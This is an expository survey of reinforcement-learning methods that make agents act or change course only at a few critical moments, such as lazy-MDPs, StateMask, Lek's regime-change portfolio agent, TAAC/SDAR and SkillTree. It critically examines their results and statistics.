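In one grid world, Jacq and colleagues had the agent cross three rivers by bridge, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −100 for falling into a river. The default policy was optimal everywhere except on the bridges, where it moved at random, and the lazy gap was positive only there. This confirms that the calculation works, but the researchers had chosen where the default policy would make mistakes.

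A second grid world is a better test because its default was random everywhere. The agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a treasure, and only the treasure earned a reward. As the researchers raised η from 0.008 to 0.05, the agent took control in fewer and fewer cells, until it did so only where it had to pass between rooms or was close to the treasure.

The random default can also help training. The researchers added an apple worth 0.1 to the same world, and eating it ended the episode. Ordinary Q-learning mostly learned to eat the apple. With the penalty η at 0.03, the agent kept moving randomly where that was harmless, and eventually found the key and the treasure. With η at 0.05, it never took control. The useful range of penalties was therefore narrow, and a designer who hadn't computed the limits could easily miss it.

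The researchers trained DQN, a standard deep Q-learning agent, on lazy versions of Atari games, using a random default. In Breakout, the agent took control only shortly before the ball reached the paddle. In Bowling, it took control while aiming and deferred to the default once the ball was rolling, when its actions had no effect on the throw. In Ms Pacman, it mostly took control to escape ghosts, reach power-ups or collect several bonuses in a row. These examples are persuasive, but they are selected stretches of play that the researchers judged by intuition.

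They also compared scores with ordinary DQN on six hard-to-explore games, using six penalties from 0.005 to 0.2 and three training runs each. The paper's text gives rounded results for four of them.

| Game | Score relative to DQN | Share of steps controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | Almost 100% | Under 10% |
| Zaxxon | 80% | Under 30% |
| Private Eye | Over 100% | 20% |
| Frostbite | 200% | Not stated (low penalties) |

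In Gravitar, the lazy agent acts at random more than 90 percent of the time and still matches DQN. This may be because few moments in the game matter, or because DQN had learned little. The second explanation is plausible because agents like DQN explore badly in these games. The random default's score would help to tell the two apart, but the percentages are measured from zero instead, which makes the lazy agent look better if random play earns points. The table also shows favourable results from a range of penalties, and three runs are few for Atari.

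In a longer version of the paper, Jacq and colleagues replaced the random default with a DQN agent at half its final performance and tested 60 games. With the penalty η at 0.05, the median score rose faster than that of DQN trained from scratch and more steadily than that of an agent that continued training from the same weights, but it ended no higher than DQN's. Choosing the best penalty separately for each game produced a clear gain, but that choice was made after seeing the scores.

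### Important compared with what?

The lazy gap is one of several measures of how much a state matters. The action gap is the difference between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions, and importance advising uses the difference between the best and the worst. Suppose a state has ten actions, of which two earn 1 and eight earn 0. The action gap is zero because the top two are equally good. Importance advising gives 1, and the lazy gap with a random default is 0.8. If nine actions earn 1 and one earns 0, importance advising still gives 1, while the lazy gap falls to 0.1. Of these measures, only the lazy gap depends on how likely the default is to choose badly.

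In the key-and-treasure world, the lazy gap picked out the states around the key, the doors and the treasure. Jacq and colleagues found that the action gap marked every state on the best path about equally and that importance advising mostly reflected closeness to the reward. This comparison used one small grid world and was judged by eye, and the lazy gap had an adjustable penalty that the other measures lack. When there are only two actions, the default is random and all three measures use the same Q-values, they rank states identically because the lazy gap is half of each of the other two.

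The results can also mislead because they depend on the default. In the three-state chain, suppose the default always goes right in state 2 and left in state 3. The gaps become 0, 0 and 0.1. With η at 0.05, the agent takes control only in state 3, even though ten times as much is at stake in state 2. This shows where the default needs help, but not where the task is dangerous. Jacq and colleagues argue that only particular defaults reveal a state's overall importance. If the default is random, states where the agent defers are probably unimportant. If the default mixes optimal and random actions, states where the agent takes control are probably important.

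Raising the penalty η can add states to the list of those where the agent takes control, as well as remove them. Suppose the default goes left at a fork. The left road returns 1.1 if the agent takes control twice later, and 0.5 less for each of those interventions it skips. The right road returns 1 with no further intervention. With η at 0.05, going left is worth 1.1 − 0.1 = 1.0 and turning right is worth 0.95, so the agent defers at the fork. With η at 0.2, going left is worth 0.7 and turning right 0.8, so the agent takes control. The number of interventions has dropped from two to one, but the fork is now on the list and the two later states are not. The fork's lazy gap has risen from 0 to 0.3, although the roads and their rewards are the same. Anyone presenting such a list should therefore state the default and the penalty, and ideally show the list for several penalties.

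Even with these details, the list answers only a limited question. Jacq and colleagues say that explanations answer "why" questions, which "is not what we tackle here". Still, a lazy agent's own decision rule gives part of an answer by comparing taking control with a definite alternative. The agent took control in state 2 because it estimated that doing so was worth 0.5 more than leaving the choice to the default, which exceeded its threshold of 0.1. The comparison doesn't show which features of the state made the gap large, or why the agent preferred its chosen action to another that was also better than the default. A DQN agent also has a separate output for the lazy action, so its choices may differ slightly from those the computed gap implies.

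The random default also creates a practical problem, because the agent acts at random between interventions, which is acceptable in Breakout but not in an insulin pump. Outside games, the default usually has to be something sensible, such as keeping the current dose or portfolio. The agent's interventions then show where that default fails. All these experiments used discrete actions. For continuous actions, Jacq and colleagues only suggest pairing a default actor with a learned one.

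### Committing to an action, or paying for it

An agent can make fewer decisions without having a default policy. In *TempoRL*, Biedenkapp, Rajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents to choose an action and then how long to repeat it. One part of the agent chooses the action a in the usual way, and a second part chooses the number of steps j, up to a maximum J, based on the state and that action. A repeated action is an option that runs for a fixed number of steps, and the agent learns its value like that of any other option. Training is efficient because a repetition of length j contains all the shorter ones, so the agent can learn from j(j + 1)/2 repetitions at once.

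On a grid world with a cliff, the agent learned to reach the goal more than 12 times faster than ordinary Q-learning. Averaged over training, it made 5.2 decisions per episode, compared with 27.9 for Q-learning. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, it made about 50 decisions, roughly a third as many as DQN. In Ms Pacman, it reached the same final score as DQN with about a third fewer decisions, and in Freeway it scored close to the maximum of 34 while DQN stayed near 25. A lunar landing task offered little opportunity to reduce the number of decisions, and the agent learned to make a new one at almost every step.

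Biedenkapp and colleagues also tested one task with a continuous action, setting the torque to swing up and balance a pendulum. They chose it because holding a torque for too long almost certainly overshoots. Their agent learned slightly more slowly than the ordinary continuous-control agent (0.88 to 0.90 on a normalised learning measure, against 0.92) but needed only about half as many decisions.

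They conclude that the method makes policies easier to interpret because it shows when the agent expects to need a new decision, but their own results show that a new decision doesn't have to mark a moment that matters. In Mountain Car, once the agent had enough momentum, it kept choosing the same action for the maximum of ten steps, so many of its "decisions" came from the limit on repetition. In the cliff world, the number of decisions rose late in training because several repetition lengths had become equally good and the program chose among them at random. Jacq and colleagues make the related criticism that an agent repeating an action is still imposing its choice, so the pauses between decisions don't show where that choice is unimportant.

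The designer adds the lazy agent's penalty to make it selective, but in other problems acting has a real cost. In 2023, David Mguni and other researchers introduced LICRA, a method for learning to act selectively when actions are costly and budgets are limited. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints*, a later paper by Mguni, Yang and colleagues, introduced MINT, which also lets the agent choose how long an intervention's effect should last. At each step, a selector compares the value of doing nothing, of an intervention with an immediate effect and of one whose effect persists. Separate policies decide how strong each intervention should be. Fast-acting and long-acting insulin are examples of the two types.

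The agent also observes how much effect remains from earlier interventions and how much of its budget is left. In a simulated day with diabetes, MINT kept glucose in the healthy range 90.9 percent of the time with 40 interventions over 288 steps. An agent with the same information and two kinds of insulin, but no separate selector, did so 64.7 percent of the time with about 44 interventions. The comparison is a fair test of deciding whether to act separately from how much, but it covers only one virtual patient, one pattern of meals and five training runs.

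On a simulated running robot with continuous controls, MINT scored 1,650 on average and the agent without a selector scored 1,676. MINT used 1,000 interventions instead of 2,000. An episode has 1,000 steps, so MINT, with no limit on its budget, still acted at essentially every step. It halved its interventions only by using one of the two control channels at a time. The record of its choices therefore shows which channel it used but almost nothing about when acting mattered.

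Mguni and colleagues present MINT as a control method, not an explanation method. Intervention budgets and lasting effects both make the timing of actions harder to interpret. An agent may ignore a moderately high glucose reading because the reading is harmless, because an earlier dose is still working, or because it is saving its last few interventions for dinner. The dose times alone can't distinguish these cases. Seeing the values of the agent's three options, the remaining budget, and the residual effect of earlier doses would help a lot.

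### Critical states of a finished agent

All of the methods so far require training a new agent. Explaining an existing agent requires a post-hoc method. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) provides one by reversing the lazy agent's logic. It leaves the trained agent unchanged and trains a second network, the mask, to decide at each step whether to replace the agent's action with a random one. The mask learns to keep the expected return as close as possible to the original, and it earns a tunable bonus for masking more steps. The critical states are those where the mask keeps the agent's action.

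The mask has to preserve the agent's original return rather than raise it. A random action might do better than a mediocre agent's own choice, so a mask that maximised return could replace the agent's worst decisions and label them unimportant, even though they may have affected its result most. Cheng and colleagues found that preserving the return gave more faithful explanations for poorly trained agents. Across ten games, the masked agents' returns differed from the originals by 5 percent on average and 15 percent at most.

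They then tested whether the states identified as critical really were. In each recorded episode, they found the longest unbroken run of steps among those a method ranked highest. They replayed the episode up to that run, took random actions throughout it, and then let the agent finish. If the ranking is good, randomizing a short run should change the reward a lot. StateMask scored higher than three alternatives, including the lazy gap, in every game and at every setting they tried. A later paper, *RICE* (2024), reports similar fidelity with faster training.

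A second test used the rankings to attack the agent by disturbing 10 percent of its steps. The table shows the change in its win rate in percentage points.

| Game | Steps chosen by lazy gap | Steps chosen by StateMask |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | −36.2 | −84.9 |
| You Shall Not Pass | −28.9 | −35.9 |
| Connect 4 | −22.6 | −35.4 |
| DouDizhu (card game) | −25.2 | −29.9 |
| StarCraft II | −72.0 | −83.0 |

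The You Shall Not Pass row is the most relevant to continuous control because its agent is a simulated humanoid runner whose actions have 17 continuous components. Critical moments can evidently be found for such an agent, although StateMask's advantage over the lazy gap is much smaller than in Pong.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to lazy-MDPs. Cheng and colleagues computed the lazy gap from the Q-values of agents trained in the ordinary way, rather than agents penalized for taking control. A real lazy agent's policy decides when to take control, so the record of those moments is accurate by construction. StateMask uses a second network to estimate which states are critical, so its estimates need this kind of testing.

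The researchers also showed 41 people videos of a simulated football penalty shootout, with critical moments highlighted by StateMask and the three alternatives, and asked which highlights best matched their intuition. When the agent played well, 71 percent chose StateMask's highlights, and 59 percent did so when it played less well. The participants were a convenience sample, and about 29 percent were experts in the field. An agent can have critical moments that no one would expect, and a method that correctly found them would do worse when judged by intuition.

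StateMask can miss important states whose effects cancel out. If an agent makes a serious mistake and then recovers well in the same episode, randomising its actions at both points may leave the return unchanged, so the mask may mark both as unimportant. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also acknowledge that a list of important states may not be the best thing to show people, and they hope to turn such states into understandable descriptions of strategy.

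## Can an agent with continuous actions be made to change course only rarely?

StateMask identifies the important moments of an agent that acts at every step. Lek instead wanted an agent with continuous actions that would act at only a few moments. Jacq and colleagues had suggested pairing a default actor with a learned one, but they hadn't tried it. Lek built two such agents for the savings problem and compared them with an agent that never changes its portfolio and with agents that can change it every year.

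### The task and the two extremes

The agent sets seven portfolio weights each year for forty years, aiming to turn $100,000 into $400,000 after inflation. The choice of its 17 inputs comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Goal-Based Wealth Management* (Kadhum, 2022), an earlier thesis written with Ortec Finance.

Forty years of market history make up only one episode, far too little for training. Lek therefore used 15,000 scenarios from Ortec Finance's scenario generator, which fits a statistical model to more than 600 economic and financial series and then simulates new ones. He trained on 70 percent of the scenarios, validated on 15 percent and tested on the remaining 15 percent, or 2,250.

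The static agent, which keeps one portfolio throughout, chose 52 percent emerging-market shares, 24 percent property, 17 percent high-yield bonds and 7 percent world shares. It reached the goal in 60 percent of the test futures. Two unrestricted agents, one trained with PPO and the other with TD3 (a refinement of DDPG), each reached it in 87 percent. Both tended to move into cash once they had reached the goal, which makes sense because further wealth doesn't increase the reward.

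### A fixed portfolio as the default

In the first design, which Lek calls the meta-controller framework, an actor trained with TD3 proposes seven new portfolio weights each year. A separate Q-network takes the state as input and estimates the value of using the default portfolio that year and the value of using the actor's weights. The default is the static agent's portfolio. The agent takes the option with the higher estimated value, and it incurs the penalty η in every year that it doesn't use the default.

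This arrangement avoids the two calculations that make the lazy gap hard to compute with continuous actions. It doesn't need to average over actions, because the default is a single action, or search for the best action, because it uses the actor's proposal instead.

The actor and the controller learn together. The untrained actor makes poor proposals at first, so the controller would soon learn to reject them all and stay with the default. Lek prevented this by randomly reversing the controller's choice, often at first and less often as training went on.

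Lek trained agents with a range of penalties. One used the default in about 80 percent of years and reached the goal in 79 percent of the test futures. Departing from the default in about eight of the forty years was therefore enough to gain 19 of the 27 percentage points between the static and unrestricted agents. He took this as a sign that a few critical states decide most of the outcome.

The departures were hard to follow because the agent made short, drastic moves. Lek attributes this to the penalty. Holding a different portfolio for k years incurs a total penalty of kη, so the penalty adds up for a moderate shift that helps a little each year, while a radical one-year shift incurs it only once.

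That can't be the whole explanation, because the unrestricted agents also jumped between assets and faced no penalty. The reward depends only on final wealth, so an agent has no reason to prefer a smooth path. The network's output layer probably also contributed. In an appendix, Lek shows that at its usual setting, softmax (a standard way of turning a network's outputs into weights that add up to one) tends to concentrate the portfolio. When he adjusted the setting, risk fell and, up to a point, the agents reached the goal more often.

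### Making the last choice the new default

In the second design, called the regime-change agent, an accepted proposal becomes the new default. The agent incurs a penalty of η in the year it changes its portfolio and none for keeping the new one. This table compares the penalty for a departure under the two designs, ignoring discounting.

| Plan | Fixed default | Last choice as default |
|---|---|---|
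| Change and never return | η for every remaining year | η |
| Change for k years, then return | kη | 2η |

The second design doubles the penalty for a one-year departure and lowers it for any departure longer than two years. Suppose η is 0.0025, and a moderate shift raises the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points for each year the agent holds it. Over ten years, the shift gains 0.01, but the penalty is 0.025 in the first design and at most 0.005 in the second. A drastic one-year move that gains 0.004 has a penalty of 0.0025 in the first design and 0.005 in the second. The drastic move is therefore worth making only under the first design, and the moderate shift only under the second.

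Lek chose a penalty of 0.0025 and a discount factor of 0.99. A reward of 1 in the last year is therefore worth 0.99³⁹, or about 0.68, at the first decision. If we ignore any effect on later penalties, a change in the first year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by at least about 0.37 percentage points, compared with 0.25 points in the last year.

The resulting agent left its portfolio unchanged in 77 percent of years, making about nine changes in forty years, and reached the goal in 84 percent of the test futures. In the examples Lek plots, the agent holds its allocations for long stretches and mostly moves towards safer assets over time. Another agent, trained with a different penalty, left its portfolio unchanged about 90 percent of the time and succeeded in about 85 percent of futures.

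| Agent | Years on the default | Goal reached | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| Fixed default | About 80% | 79% | 70% |
| Regime change | 77% | 84% | 89% |
| Regime change, different penalty | About 90% | About 85% | About 93% |
| Unrestricted | Not applicable | 87% | 100% |

The last column uses the static agent as the baseline, so the regime-change agent's share is (84 − 60) / (87 − 60). Its loss of three points is well below the theoretical limit, which with these settings is 12 points even for a perfectly trained agent. That limit follows from the same argument that shows a lazy agent loses at most η for each intervention it avoids.

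However, Lek changed two things at once. In the first design, the controller receives only the state, so it has to evaluate a proposal without having the proposal as input. In the second, it also receives the proposed weights. This extra information may account for some of the improvement from 79 to 84 percent.

Yu, Xu and Zhang (2021) provide evidence for that in *TAAC*, where they developed a similar agent for robots and vehicles. At each step their actor proposes a new continuous action, and a second stage chooses between it and the previous action. They compared this with a version that decides whether to repeat before it knows the new action. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best method on each task, their agent averaged 0.96 over 14 tasks and the other version averaged 0.69. Giving the other version the same rule for learning from several steps at once raised its score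 only to 0.74. Lek could have separated the two effects by training a regime-change agent whose controller couldn't see the proposal.

In one variation, Lek removed the controller from the trained regime-change agent and let the actor set the weights every year. On historical market data, this actor changed the weights more gradually than the unrestricted agent did. Training an actor on choices that will last seems to make its choices steadier. Lek doesn't give this actor's success rate on the test futures, so it's unclear how much the controller adds after training.

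### Reading the preference

Lek combines the controller's two outputs into a single number for each year, the preference. His thesis is inconsistent about its sign. It defines the preference as the value of changing minus the value of keeping, and then replaces the value of changing with the highest value of any action. Keeping is one of those actions, so the result can never be negative. Yet in the text and plots, negative values mean a decision to change and large positive values are a reason to stay, so anyone who applied the formula to the plots would read every recommendation backwards.

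The convention that fits the plots is

$$P(s) = Q(s, \text{keep}) - Q(s, \text{change})$$

so a negative preference means that the agent changes its portfolio. If G is the lazy gap between the proposal and the current portfolio, then P = η − G, and the preference turns negative exactly when the gap exceeds the penalty.

In this task, a preference of −0.02 in the first year means that the agent values changing now 0.02 more than keeping, after penalties. Dividing 0.02 by 0.68 to undo the discounting gives roughly three percentage points of extra chance of success.

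"Keep" means keeping the portfolio for this year only, with the option to change it next year. A positive preference can therefore come from a portfolio that the agent is likely to hold for decades or from one that it is likely to drop in a year. Lek proposes that a pension board could use the preference as a running check on its own allocation, but a board that plans to hold a portfolio for ten years needs the value of holding it for ten years, which the controller doesn't estimate. The board's portfolio may also differ from those used to train the controller, which came from the controller's own actor.

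The preference explains the agent's decision exactly, because its sign determines whether the agent changes the portfolio. It is less certain that the preference describes the investor's prospects correctly. A difference of a few thousandths between success probabilities can decide whether the agent changes, so a small error in either output could reverse the sign. Lek didn't compare the preferences with outcomes, although his simulated task would allow it. He could simulate many futures from the same state, keep the portfolio in half of them, change it in the other half, and compare the success rates.

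### How solid is the 84 percent?

Sampling error is the smallest concern. With 2,250 test futures, each success rate has a standard error between 0.7 and 1.0 percentage points. Even if the agents' results are treated as independent, the five-point difference between Lek's two designs is about four times its standard error, and the three-point shortfall from the unrestricted agents is about three times its standard error. The 89 percent share of the gap has a standard error of about four percentage points.

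Variation between training runs may be much larger, but it hasn't been measured here because Lek reports no repeated runs of the same design with different random seeds. He warns that small changes in the seed or settings can alter an agent's behaviour, and that it is hard to tell whether differences in performance are significant. A higher penalty can't improve an optimal agent's performance on the task, yet the agent that changed less often scored about a point higher. That difference is within sampling error, but it shows that one-point differences between these agents mean very little. A third unrestricted agent in the thesis reached the goal in 88 percent of test futures, and using it as the reference lowers the regime-change agent's share from 89 to 86 percent.

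Lek also says he picked the best settings by their scores on the test futures, which makes the reported scores too high. If ten equally good agents had independent sampling errors of 0.8 points, the best of them would appear about 1.2 points better than it was. Lek doesn't say how many settings he tried. The bias affects all of his agents, so it may partly cancel in the comparisons, but only if he tried as many settings for each.

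The test futures come from the same generator as the training futures, so an agent can raise its test score by learning regularities that exist in the generator but not in markets. Testing the agents on futures from a different generator would show how much this affects the results.

The static portfolio is also a rather weak baseline, because it keeps more than half the money in emerging-market shares even after the investor has passed the goal. A simple rule, which Lek didn't test, could hold the same portfolio until wealth is somewhat above $400,000 and then move to cash. The margin is needed because cash trails inflation in these futures. This rule makes only one change and needs hardly any explanation. If it reached, say, 75 percent, the regime-change agent's advantage over a readable alternative would shrink from 24 points to 9.

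Trading costs, which his description of the task doesn't include, could favour the regime-change agent. In *Mean–Variance Portfolio Selection by Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the method that traded least did better than agents trained with DDPG and PPO even without trading costs, and its lead grew when the researchers charged 0.5 percent on each trade. The unrestricted savings agents, which often moved nearly everything from one asset to another, would presumably lose more to these costs than an agent that changes course nine times.

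But keeping the weights fixed still requires trading. If an investor holds half the fund in shares and half in bonds, and shares rise by 20 percent, shares become 54.5 percent of the fund. Restoring the default weights means selling some shares. The trading agent in *When News Gets Old* (2026) has a hold action that makes no trades. It keeps the same number of shares and lets the weights drift, which is what an investor would more naturally mean by leaving a portfolio alone.

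Lek's penalty is also the same whether the agent moves one percentage point of the fund or all of it. *Attention-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Portfolio Optimization* (2025) instead penalizes its agent according to how much it trades. This is closer to most real trading costs, but it gives the agent no reason to combine ten small adjustments into one, so a flat penalty is better for producing a short list of decisions to explain.

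### Other agents that pay to change

The idea behind the regime-change agent predates the thesis. *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) showed that penalizing an agent for switching options is equivalent to giving the current option a margin, so that the agent keeps it unless an alternative is better by more than that margin. *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (2019) applied a fictitious penalty whenever the agent changed its action, and added the previous action to the state, as Lek later did. The agent repeats an action until the cumulative advantage of switching exceeds the penalty. The date of a change is therefore easy to misread. An investor whose agent changes the portfolio in 2031 might conclude that something happened that year, even though the old portfolio had been slightly worse than the alternative since 2028.

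More recent control systems penalize changes in nearly the same way. In *Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Event-Triggered Control* (2026), an agent for an insulin pump outputs a continuous infusion rate and a separate yes-or-no choice about whether to update the rate. It receives a penalty only when it updates. The penalty is meant to reduce communication between devices, but the record of updates could serve as a list of decisions, as with the investor's portfolio changes.

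An experiment with a soft robotic arm gives some evidence that such a list can be meaningful. *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Enhanced Event-Triggered Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2026) describes an agent that decides when the arm's controller should recompute its plan. With an update penalty of 0.1, the agent triggered updates almost constantly. With penalties of 0.5 and 1.0, the updates clustered around changes in the target position, where a person would expect them. The arm also briefly strayed further from its target after sharp changes.

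An agent may have no reason to limit its course changes unless they are penalized. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (2026), an air traffic control agent issued an average of 113 commands per episode, almost one at every step, and often alternated between left and right to stay on its route.

In *Timing is Everything*, Mguni, Sootla and colleagues (2022) tested whether a separate decision about when to act helps if each action reduces the reward. Their agent, LICRA, has an actor that proposes an action and a gate that either lets it through or blocks it. In a small investment problem with a fixed fee per trade, LICRA averaged 26.40 over 20 runs and ordinary PPO averaged 19.60. The actions in this problem were discrete, because the agents could only move a tenth of one asset into the other. In a driving task with continuous acceleration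 and braking, each use carried a fixed penalty plus one that grew with its strength. LICRA scored 2.63 on this task and PPO scored 0.24, over five runs.

These results support a two-part controller, but they don't address Lek's main claim, that an agent can make few changes and still do nearly as well on the original task, where changes aren't penalized. The scores include a penalty for acting, so LICRA could win by incurring fewer penalties. Work on agents that choose how long to wait between actions has the same limitation. *When to Sense and Control?* (2024) reports that such agents outperformed agents acting at a fixed rate, and *Sample-efficient and Scalable Exploration in Continuous-Time RL* (2025) reports equal or better returns with fewer interactions, but both penalized each interaction.

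### Robots hold still less often

Yu and colleagues did not penalize the agent for changing its action, so their results show how often it repeats a continuous action without an artificial incentive. After training, the agent repeated its previous action in 89 percent of steps when driving an underpowered car up a hill, 55 percent when driving through a simulated town, and 49 percent when picking up an object with a robot arm, but only 1 percent when making a half-cheetah run.

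They were surprised that the agent still repeated actions after training, since a perfect continuous controller should nearly always be able to improve slightly on its last action. They suggest that the old and new actions often have almost equal estimated values, so repeating the old one does not hurt performance. A long stretch without a change may therefore mean only that several actions would have done equally well.

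There is better evidence from walking and running robots, which are a harder test. *Select before Act* (Nie, Fu and Gao, 2025) compared several ways of repeating actions, with at least ten training runs for each method. Its own method, SDAR, decides separately for each joint whether to keep the last command, while TAAC keeps or replaces the whole action. The table gives the average return and the average number of steps between new commands. The ordinary agent, SAC, issues new commands at every step.

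| Task | SAC return | TAAC return | TAAC steps | SDAR return | SDAR steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 276 | 261 | 3.05 | 282 | 11.18 |
| Walker | 5,305 | 5,660 | 1.30 | 6,028 | 2.96 |
| Half-cheetah | 13,122 | 11,148 | 1.02 | 15,131 | 1.22 |
| Humanoid | 6,184 | 7,308 | 1.21 | 7,483 | 1.67 |

On the same measure, Lek's regime-change agent averages 4.3 years between changes. TAAC averages at most 1.3 steps on the three walking and running bodies, so it replaced the whole action in at least three quarters of steps. A penalty would make it hold actions for longer, but would probably reduce its return considerably. When Nie and colleagues made an agent hold every action for four steps, its return was 11 percent below SAC's on the walker and 18 percent below on the humanoid. On the half-cheetah, holding each action for only two steps reduced the return by 36 percent.

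The investor's problem is unusually well suited to rare changes because a sensible portfolio stays sensible for years. A running leg has to reverse direction several times a second, so no single set of torques can serve as a regime. SDAR partly avoids this problem by letting some joints hold while others change, and it had the highest average return on all three bodies. But the savings agent was easy to explain because it made a single decision to keep or change, whereas SDAR makes one for each joint. With 17 joint commands, there are 2¹⁷, or 131,072, possible combinations at every step. For such bodies, what stays constant between decisions probably has to be a pattern of movement, such as a gait, instead of a fixed action.

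## Can a small decision tree steer a robot by choosing among learned skills?

In *SkillTree*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2025) built a robot controller that uses a decision tree to choose a skill, or reusable pattern of movement, every ten steps. A neural network then turns the skill into motion.

In one test, a simulated arm had to open a microwave, move a kettle, turn on a burner and switch on a light, in that order. An episode lasts 280 steps and the arm needs nine control values at each step, so a full record of its actions has 2,520 numbers. With skills that each last ten steps, the same episode is 28 choices from a list of 16 skills. The tree makes each choice with at most six comparisons, so a person could check a whole episode by reading at most 168.

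### Turning demonstrations into a table of skills

The skills come from recordings of the arm doing other jobs. The kitchen data has 601 recordings, none of which completes more than three subtasks. The method cuts them into ten-step segments, and an encoder network turns the states and actions of each segment into a vector, z_e. A table holds one vector for each skill (16 in the kitchen, 8 in one of the other tasks), and the segment gets the number of the nearest one:

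$$k = \arg\min_j \lVert z_e - e_j \rVert$$

Suppose the encoder's output is (0.9, 0.2) and the table holds (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first entry is nearer, so the segment becomes an example of skill 1. The technical name for this step is vector quantization. A decoder network then reads the skill's vector and the current state and outputs an action at each of the ten steps. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=1}^{10} \lVert \pi_l(s_t, e_k) - a_t \rVert^2 + \lVert \mathrm{sg}[z_e] - e_k \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert z_e - \mathrm{sg}[e_k] \rVert^2 - \log p(k \mid s_1)$$

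The first term penalizes the decoder, π_l, for actions that differ from the recorded ones. The second moves the table entry towards the encoder's output, and the third, weighted by β, moves the encoder's output towards the entry. The symbol sg means training treats the quantity in brackets as a constant. The last term trains the skill prior, p, which predicts from the segment's first state which skill the demonstrator was about to use.

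The skill prior comes from SPiRL, SkillTree's main neural competitor, introduced in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors* (Pertsch, Lee and Lim, 2020). In SPiRL, each skill is a vector of ten real numbers rather than an entry in a table, so there are infinitely many skills, and a neural network chooses among them. Most skills are pointless in any given state (the microwave may already be open), so an agent that tries them at random learns very slowly. In SPiRL's kitchen and block-stacking tests, agents without the prior rarely accomplished anything.

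SkillTree uses the prior in the same way. The high-level policy π_h learns from reward, but it pays for departing from what the demonstrators would have done:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r^+_t - \alpha\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_h(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\Vert\, p(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

Here r⁺ is the total reward over the ten steps of a skill, and D_KL measures how far the policy's skill probabilities are from the prior's. The algorithm adjusts the weight α during training to keep D_KL near a target. The agent may therefore choose a skill because it earns more reward or because demonstrators usually chose it in that situation, and the finished tree doesn't show which.

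### From a soft tree to a hard one

An ordinary decision tree sends each input left or right. A tiny change to a threshold usually changes nothing and occasionally flips a decision, which gives gradient-based training nothing to work with. Wen and colleagues therefore train a soft tree, in which each node goes left with probability

$$P(\text{left}) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

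where x is the list of inputs and w and b are the node's learned weights and offset. If w·x + b is 2, the probability of going left is 0.88. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it, and each leaf holds a fixed set of probabilities for the skills. Everything in the tree now varies smoothly, so a modified version of SAC can train it. The skill prior is a soft tree of the same shape, and its parameters serve as the policy's starting point.

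The soft tree isn't very readable. At depth six it has 63 nodes and 64 leaves, and in the kitchen each node weighs all 60 inputs, which makes 3,843 numbers before counting the leaves. The last stage therefore replaces it with an ordinary "hard" tree, in which each node compares one input with one threshold. Wen and colleagues ran the trained agent for 1,000 episodes, recorded which skill it chose in each state, and fitted the hard tree to those pairs. For the version that scored best, they used only episodes with at least two completed subtasks (one in the office task described below).

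They also fitted a hard tree of depth three, which completed an average of 3.03 of the four kitchen subtasks. It has seven tests and eight leaves, so it can use at most half of the 16 skills. The tests use only five of the 60 inputs, two describing the arm and three describing objects. The tree is small for this job, but someone unfamiliar with it still couldn't follow it, because one test is whether object coordinate 10 is at most 0.01, and the leaves contain skill numbers.

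### Did the tree match the neural agents?

The researchers used four simulated tasks with sparse rewards. Two were kitchen tasks, the kettle task and one with two cabinets. The third was a desk task from the CALVIN benchmark (open a drawer, turn on a bulb, move a slider, turn on an LED), and the fourth was an office task of putting objects into containers. The table shows the average number of completed subtasks and the spread.

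| Agent | Kitchen, kettle | Kitchen, cabinets | CALVIN | Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPiRL | 3.08 ± 0.46 | 2.82 ± 1.08 | 2.80 ± 1.42 | 1.48 ± 0.96 |
| SPiRL with a skill table | 2.97 ± 0.41 | 2.04 ± 0.85 | 2.10 ± 0.81 | 1.69 ± 0.64 |
| SkillTree, soft tree | 2.90 ± 0.42 | 2.58 ± 0.80 | 1.90 ± 0.90 | 2.00 ± 0.00 |
| SkillTree, hard tree | 3.06 ± 0.65 | 2.52 ± 0.82 | 2.42 ± 0.49 | 2.00 ± 0.00 |
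| SkillTree, hard tree, filtered data | 3.25 ± 0.70 | 2.62 ± 0.76 | 3.00 ± 0.00 | 2.00 ± 0.00 |
| Ordinary tree copying SPiRL | 2.11 ± 0.92 | 1.16 ± 0.78 | 1.02 ± 0.20 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |

The ordinary trees did far worse than SkillTree, even though they had between 949 and 998 leaves and SkillTree had 64. SPiRL's outputs are continuous, but each leaf of an ordinary tree can hold only one fixed output. Regression trees had the same difficulty on the hopper. SkillTree avoids it by choosing from a short list of skills.

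The filtered hard tree has a higher average than SPiRL on three of the four tasks. The reported spreads appear to be standard deviations between episodes, because an agent without skills scored 0.01 ± 0.10 on CALVIN, which is what one completed subtask in 100 episodes would give. If every entry is based on 100 episodes, only the office difference is clearly beyond chance. The kettle difference is about two standard errors, and the other two differences are about one and a half. These estimates don't account for variation between training runs.

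On CALVIN, the tree's average score of 3.00 with no spread means that it completed exactly three of the four subtasks in practically every episode. SPiRL's average of 2.80 with a spread of 1.42 is possible only if it completed all four in at least a third of its episodes. The tree is more consistent, but someone who needs the LED on at the end would prefer SPiRL.

### Which change did the work?

SkillTree differs from SPiRL in several ways at once, and the middle rows of the table help to separate them.

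Replacing continuous skills with a table lowered the average score on three tasks and raised it slightly in the office. Wen and colleagues accept this because they introduced the table to make a tree possible, not to improve scores. By contrast, *Dual-Process Atomic Skill Learning* (2026) reports a higher success rate with discrete skills than with continuous ones on a manipulation benchmark (54.5 versus 32.0 percent) and nearly equal rates on a navigation task (63.9 versus 65.3 percent).

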